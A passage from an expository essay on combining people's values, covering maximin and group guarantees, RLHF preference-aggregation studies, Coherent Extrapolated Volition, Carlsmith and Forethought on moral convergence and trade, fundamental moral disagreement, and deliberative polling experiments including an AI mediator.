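Applying maximin also requires knowing what the worst-off group wants, which is hard to learn if the group is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the annotators before its results came close to the majority's. Their method learns a set of common traits from everyone's choices and uses each group's choices only to estimate how much that group cares about each trait. Like partial pooling, this uses data from the whole population to improve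 a noisy estimate for part of it. The new method raised the win rate by up to 20% over the earlier one.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats maximin as the extreme of a scale of priority for the worst off. Its method selects whose preferences to collect when there isn't time to ask everyone, and gives each group an adjustable weight. As priority for the worst off increases, the weights matter less, and beyond a certain point any set of weights leads to the same maximin choice. The paper proves this only for groups that don't overlap and whose needs can all be met at once. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging serves minorities badly, but it fixes the groups in advance and leaves methods for adjusting them to later work.

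### The case for counting groups

The best argument for group guarantees is that some minorities lose repeatedly. If the same village is outvoted on festivals, schools and land, its people live under laws they had almost no part in choosing. The link between civil war and the overlap of ethnicity and values is only a correlation, but it gives even people in the majority a reason to care. The argument depends on how much of the variation in values lies between groups, but an average over many questions may hide repeated losses, because a group can differ little from its neighbours on most issues and still lose every vote on the few it cares about most.

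A second argument appeals to self-government. Citizens of a colony may want independence even if the colonial government passes exactly the laws they would have passed. They object to others making their laws. A low between-group share does not answer this objection, because it shows only that the two populations want similar things.

Past injustice can also justify a guarantee, even for a group whose values are no different from everyone else's. If a state took a people's land, their descendants may have a claim to a veto over its use. That claim rests on history, so a survey of values couldn't confirm or refute it.

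### The case against

Someone has to decide which groups count. Villages, religions, age groups and political parties all differ somewhat in their values, and different lists of groups could produce different maximin decisions. Whoever chooses the groups therefore has much of the power that the rule was meant to share. A government could recognise only the groups that agree with it, or draw borders that leave its opponents in the minority everywhere.

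Some rules reward people for splitting into smaller groups. If a country of 100 million divides into four countries of 25 million, its people get four times as many votes under a rule of one vote per country, and twice as many under the square-root rule. If votes are proportional to population, their total stays the same.

Dissenters inside a group may lose the most. A representative who argues for Portugal's average of 5 represents neither Inês at 2 nor Duarte at 8. In the 12/48/40 survey, 80% of lasting disagreement is between compatriots, so most people who disagree with a national position are citizens of that nation. If a conservative country's government could veto international rules on divorce, the veto would protect its majority from outsiders, but it would also deprive people like Duarte of a possible ally abroad.

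Guarantees can be designed to limit this damage. A right to leave a group helps dissenters who are able to leave, and a right that belongs to each person, such as freedom of religion, protects even a minority of one without anyone having to define a group. But individual rights can't give a village its own school or a people control of their land, so they only partly replace group guarantees.

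## Aggregating what people would value on reflection

Suppose Inês rates divorce at 2 because she believes it ruins children's schooling, but would rate it at 6 if she learned she was wrong. A rule that uses her answer of 2 counts her mistake along with her values. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore propose combining the values people would have if they knew more and had thought for longer.

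Researchers have measured only the values people have now, and reflection could change the shares in almost any way. The table starts from the 60 points of lasting disagreement in the 12/48/40 survey and leaves out the 40 points of noise.

| Effect of reflection | Variance between countries | Variance within countries | Country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's answer rises by the same amount | 12 | 48 | 20% |
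| Three-quarters of the variance between countries disappears | 3 | 48 | 6% |
| Three-quarters of the variance within countries disappears | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Each person's values change independently | 12 | 108 | 10% |
| Each country's values change as a block | 72 | 48 | 60% |

In the last two rows, the changes have a variance of 60 and are unrelated to people's present values, so disagreement doubles even though everyone has reflected.

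### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which describes a goal for a future AI far more capable than people. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his "volition" is for box B. The AI would predict what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, became more like the people they want to be and matured together. It would then act on those wishes that people shared.

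Where humanity's future choices are hard to predict, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. Where wishes conflict, the result depends on how strong and consistent they are as well as on how many people have them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, for example by shutting down.

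Yudkowsky began revising these rules in the same essay. If every change required broad agreement, people might never replace a bad rule that the programmers had chosen at the start, so he came to see the rules about conflicting wishes mainly as something humanity might choose later.

Like the utilitarian sum, this proposal requires a way to compare how strongly different people want things. It gives no votes to groups, but it may not be fully anonymous. If people mature mainly among their compatriots, moving Duarte to Estonia could change what he would want on reflection, and therefore the result.

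The proposal has no built-in protection for minorities. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to add a bill of rights, because the programmers would be imposing their own morality on everyone. At most, he would appoint a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off but not alter it. He also considers giving each person's volition power only over that person, but thinks it would be risky to start this way because people might have no way to change the system. If they started by acting together, they could still choose such a system later.

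### Shared minds and shared values

The more alike people's minds are, the more likely their wishes are to agree on reflection. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary argument for this likeness in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and a random tenth of the population has each one. Only one person in a million would have all six, so natural selection would hardly favour any of them. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve step by step, with each gene becoming nearly universal before selection favours the next gene that depends on it. If so, nearly everyone has the same complex mental machinery for emotions such as joy and anger, and people differ only in the details. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes.

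Readers of the essay pointed out that the steps needn't be so strict. A gene can spread even if only 20% of people have the gene it depends on, as long as it doesn't harm the rest. Some variants are an advantage only while they are rare, so evolution can keep several personality types in a population.

Even if the argument is correct, people with the same mental machinery can have different values. Nearly everyone can feel anger, but some people feel it about blasphemy and others about censorship. Twin studies suggest that the remaining genetic differences contribute to political disagreement. Yudkowsky told one reader that the essay was not meant as groundwork for an objective human morality, and another that its argument doesn't apply to ideas, which can change in large jumps.

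### Pursuing values to extremes

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people with similar values could still want very different futures. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. For example, an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect experience, which Yudkowsky would consider worthless. But Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with that future. If a small difference in values can make an AI's ideal future worthless to us, a small difference between two people might make one person's ideal future worthless to the other.

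People can agree about nearly every choice they face and still disagree about extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that under most moral systems, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but the systems imply wildly different ideal worlds when taken to their limits. For example, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering, might prefer an empty universe.

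How much people would lose under each other's ideal futures depends on whether they still agree about the most extreme futures. Suppose Inês and Duarte each score a thousand possible futures, and their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. Inês's favourite will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on her scale and, typically, 2.9 on Duarte's. His own favourite would score about 3.2 on his scale, so hers gives him about 90% of the gain over an average future that his own would. This would still be true with a billion futures, provided the correlation stayed the same. But if the correlation vanished among the most extreme futures, Inês's favourite might be no better for Duarte than one picked at random. Carlsmith acknowledges that the case for fragility needs a much fuller account of when and why such correlations break down.

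Carlsmith takes the argument to its extreme conclusion, that each of us can trust only ourselves with the future, and perhaps only our present selves, since reading a book might change our values. He doesn't endorse it, and thinks many people would create good futures. But he calls the idea that people would converge on reflection a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". In his view, much of the apparent danger comes from imagining one person with total power. People with different values already live together, partly because laws and rivals stop any of them from remaking the world.

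In an online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, which begins with the comment *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one participant objected that if other people's values were so dangerous, every birth would be bad news for everyone already alive. Another replied that the danger arises only at extremes, and that people mostly agree about everyday matters, such as keeping oxygen in the atmosphere.

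People may not have a set of true values for an observer to discover. When someone gives different answers at different times, an observer has to decide whether the difference is noise or a change of mind. An AI that extrapolated people's wishes would have to make many such decisions, and its results could depend on how it made them.

### Trade between people who disagree

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also doubt that reflection would lead most people to the same values. People with very different goals agree today that health and wealth are important, because both are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people may turn to the ends they disagree about. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking in a random direction. Two people who start from the same place are still close together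 after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

Better reasoning might not make people's values converge. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them and still not want to act on them. If there are none, it is hard to see why everyone would reach the same view. Even two people who came to believe in maximising happiness would have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it. People may also refuse to follow their own reflections. Someone who suspects that endless ethical thought would make them care equally about everyone may still want to buy their partner a birthday present.

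Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose two groups each own half of a country's farmland and half of its coast. The first group would get 9 units of value from owning all the farmland and 1 from owning all the coast, and the second group would get the reverse. Each gets 5 units if it keeps its half of both, but 9 if they trade so that the first group owns all the farmland and the second owns all the coast. Neither group has to change its values. But if both groups wanted only farmland, they would have nothing to trade.

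The same could happen on a much larger scale. Most people might want pleasant, familiar societies in our own galaxy, while a minority might want to create as much happiness as possible in all the other galaxies. Both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. One activity can also serve two sets of values. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom could together create a society that is both blissful and wise.

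People with similar values may find it harder to trade than people with very different ones. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Variance shares measure how far apart people's answers are, so they can't show how easily people could satisfy their values together.

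Trade has other limits. Two groups that both want unlimited resources may gain little from it. A group can demand concessions by threatening to create something that another group hates, such as animal suffering, and everyone may be worse off if it carries out the threat. The result also depends on how much power each side has at the start. A majority could ban whatever a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade the most realistic route to a future close to the best possible one, but they don't think such a future is likely.

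### Fundamental disagreement

Trade would be less necessary if all moral disagreement came from mistakes, because better information and reasoning would resolve the disagreement. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may disagree only about what legalisation would lead to. Philosophers call a disagreement fundamental, or radical, if it would persist without ignorance, bias or faulty reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) entry, such cases are the most troublesome for moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths. Realists often reply that people disagree because of factual errors or self-interest, or because they haven't reflected enough.

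In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that a difference between white Americans in the South and the North is probably fundamental. They relied on work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who attributed the difference to a Southern "culture of honour" that approves of violence in response to insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding communities, where a reputation for violent revenge discouraged cattle thieves.

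The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* entry, which Doris co-wrote, describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. Some letters said he had killed a man in a fight after the man claimed to have slept with his fiancée. Others said he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they assessed, Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than Northern employers were, but the regions did not differ in their replies to the thief.

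In the other experiment, a man bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85% in Southerners and 35% in Northerners. Without the insult, cortisol rose by about 40% in both groups. The cortisol levels show that Southerners reacted more strongly, but not that they thought violence was right, so the letters are better evidence of moral disagreement.

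Doris and his co-authors argue that none of the usual explanations fits, because the employers had nothing to gain from excusing a stranger and people in both regions would agree that he had been insulted. But they call their conclusion tentative and accept that Southerners might change their minds if they fully understood how much violence the culture causes.

Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected that Southerners and Northerners may disapprove of the same violence to different degrees without disagreeing about what is right. They preferred an example from Chiapas, in Mexico. Rural Mayan people there judged causing harm to be no worse than allowing the same harm, whereas Mayan people in a nearby city and Western internet users judged it substantially worse. This is a disagreement about a moral principle, but it could disappear on reflection. According to the entry on moral disagreement, philosophers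 haven't agreed which influences count as errors. Some want to correct for the effects of emotion, for example, while others think emotions can help people see what matters. Until they settle such questions, nobody can say with confidence how much disagreement is fundamental.

History offers some reason to be optimistic about moral convergence. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines the philosopher Michael Smith's claim that we can expect present disagreements to dissolve because earlier ones that seemed hopeless have tended to. But that pattern supports convergence on reflection only if argument resolved the earlier disputes. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which abandoned polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but that doesn't show that reflection changed their minds.

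### Experiments with discussion

Researchers can observe people learning about an issue and discussing it, though they can't observe ideal reflection. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups with a moderator and questions experts, usually over a weekend. Participants answer the same survey questions before and after.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean, 2013) used deliberative polls to test whether discussion makes majority cycles less likely. It measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options, such as from left to right in politics. That share tended to rise after discussion, especially on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have learned more. Agreement about which option was best did not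 generally increase.

Discussion can help majority rule produce a clear winner even when people remain divided about what matters most. In the earlier cycle between order, prices and free speech, suppose discussion persuades Kadri to rank prices above order while keeping free speech first. Inês, Duarte and Kadri still have three different favourites, but prices, which already beat free speech, now beat order as well.

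An experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, helps separate the effects of discussing an issue from the effects of reading about it beforehand. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin, Green and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned half the participants to discuss an airport expansion first and the other half to start with how towns should share tax revenue. Discussion had little effect on opinions about the airport, a well-known local dispute, but a much larger effect on opinions about tax revenue. People may already have heard most of the arguments about the airport.

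Discussion can also change strong opinions on national issues. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn (2021) surveyed more than 500 American voters who met for a long weekend in 2019, along with a control group that did not take part. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. The parties moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals.

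Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several joint statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to pick a statement, then revises it after the members criticise it.

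Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement on the questions themselves rose by about eight percentage points, roughly the effect of 4 people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided issue. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample. The rise in agreement is more relevant here than the preference for the system's statements, since people can endorse a joint statement because it is vague enough to suit everyone.

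### Heritability and persuasion

How heritable a disagreement is doesn't tell us whether it would survive discussion, because heritability measures where present differences come from, not how easily they change. Glasses correct short-sightedness, which is highly heritable, but most adults can't get rid of a foreign accent, which comes entirely from their environment. Similarly, a man whose genes make him cautious may oppose nuclear power only until he learns how many people die from air pollution, while a woman who learned in childhood that divorce is a sin may never change her mind.

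Heritability can also stay the same while disagreement shrinks. Suppose genes account for 40 points of variance and the environment for 60, and discussion moves everyone halfway to the average. Halving every difference divides the variance by four, leaving 10 points from genes and 15 from the environment, so heritability is still 40%.

There is some evidence that the two are related in practice. Abraham Tesser's *The Importance of Heritability in Psychological Research* (1993) reported that more heritable attitudes were harder to change through social pressure. But giving in to pressure is different from responding to a good argument, and people may hold the more heritable attitudes more firmly for other reasons, such as religious commitment.

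### From a weekend to ideal reflection

Discussion experiments can show that people hold some of their present opinions because they lack information or haven't heard certain arguments. Even this conclusion requires a control group, because random error in survey answers can make people seem to become more moderate. In a survey with a reliability of 0.60, people who first answer 10 points above the average will typically answer only about 6 points above it the next time, even if they have discussed nothing in between.

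It is much harder to infer what people would value after years of thought. Changes over a weekend may fade, or they may be the start of much larger ones. Participants may also converge out of politeness or because the moderator steers them, and ideal reflection might exclude both influences. If they still disagree after a few hours, that doesn't prove the disagreement is fundamental, since they may need more time to find a mistake behind it.

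Longer experiments could test whether the result depends on the method of reflection. Researchers could randomly assign people to different briefings, moderators and discussion partners, and question them again over several years. If all the groups moved towards the same views, that would be evidence for convergence, though only within the societies studied. If they moved apart, anyone combining people's reflective values would first have to choose a method of reflection, and people would probably also disagree about which method to use.
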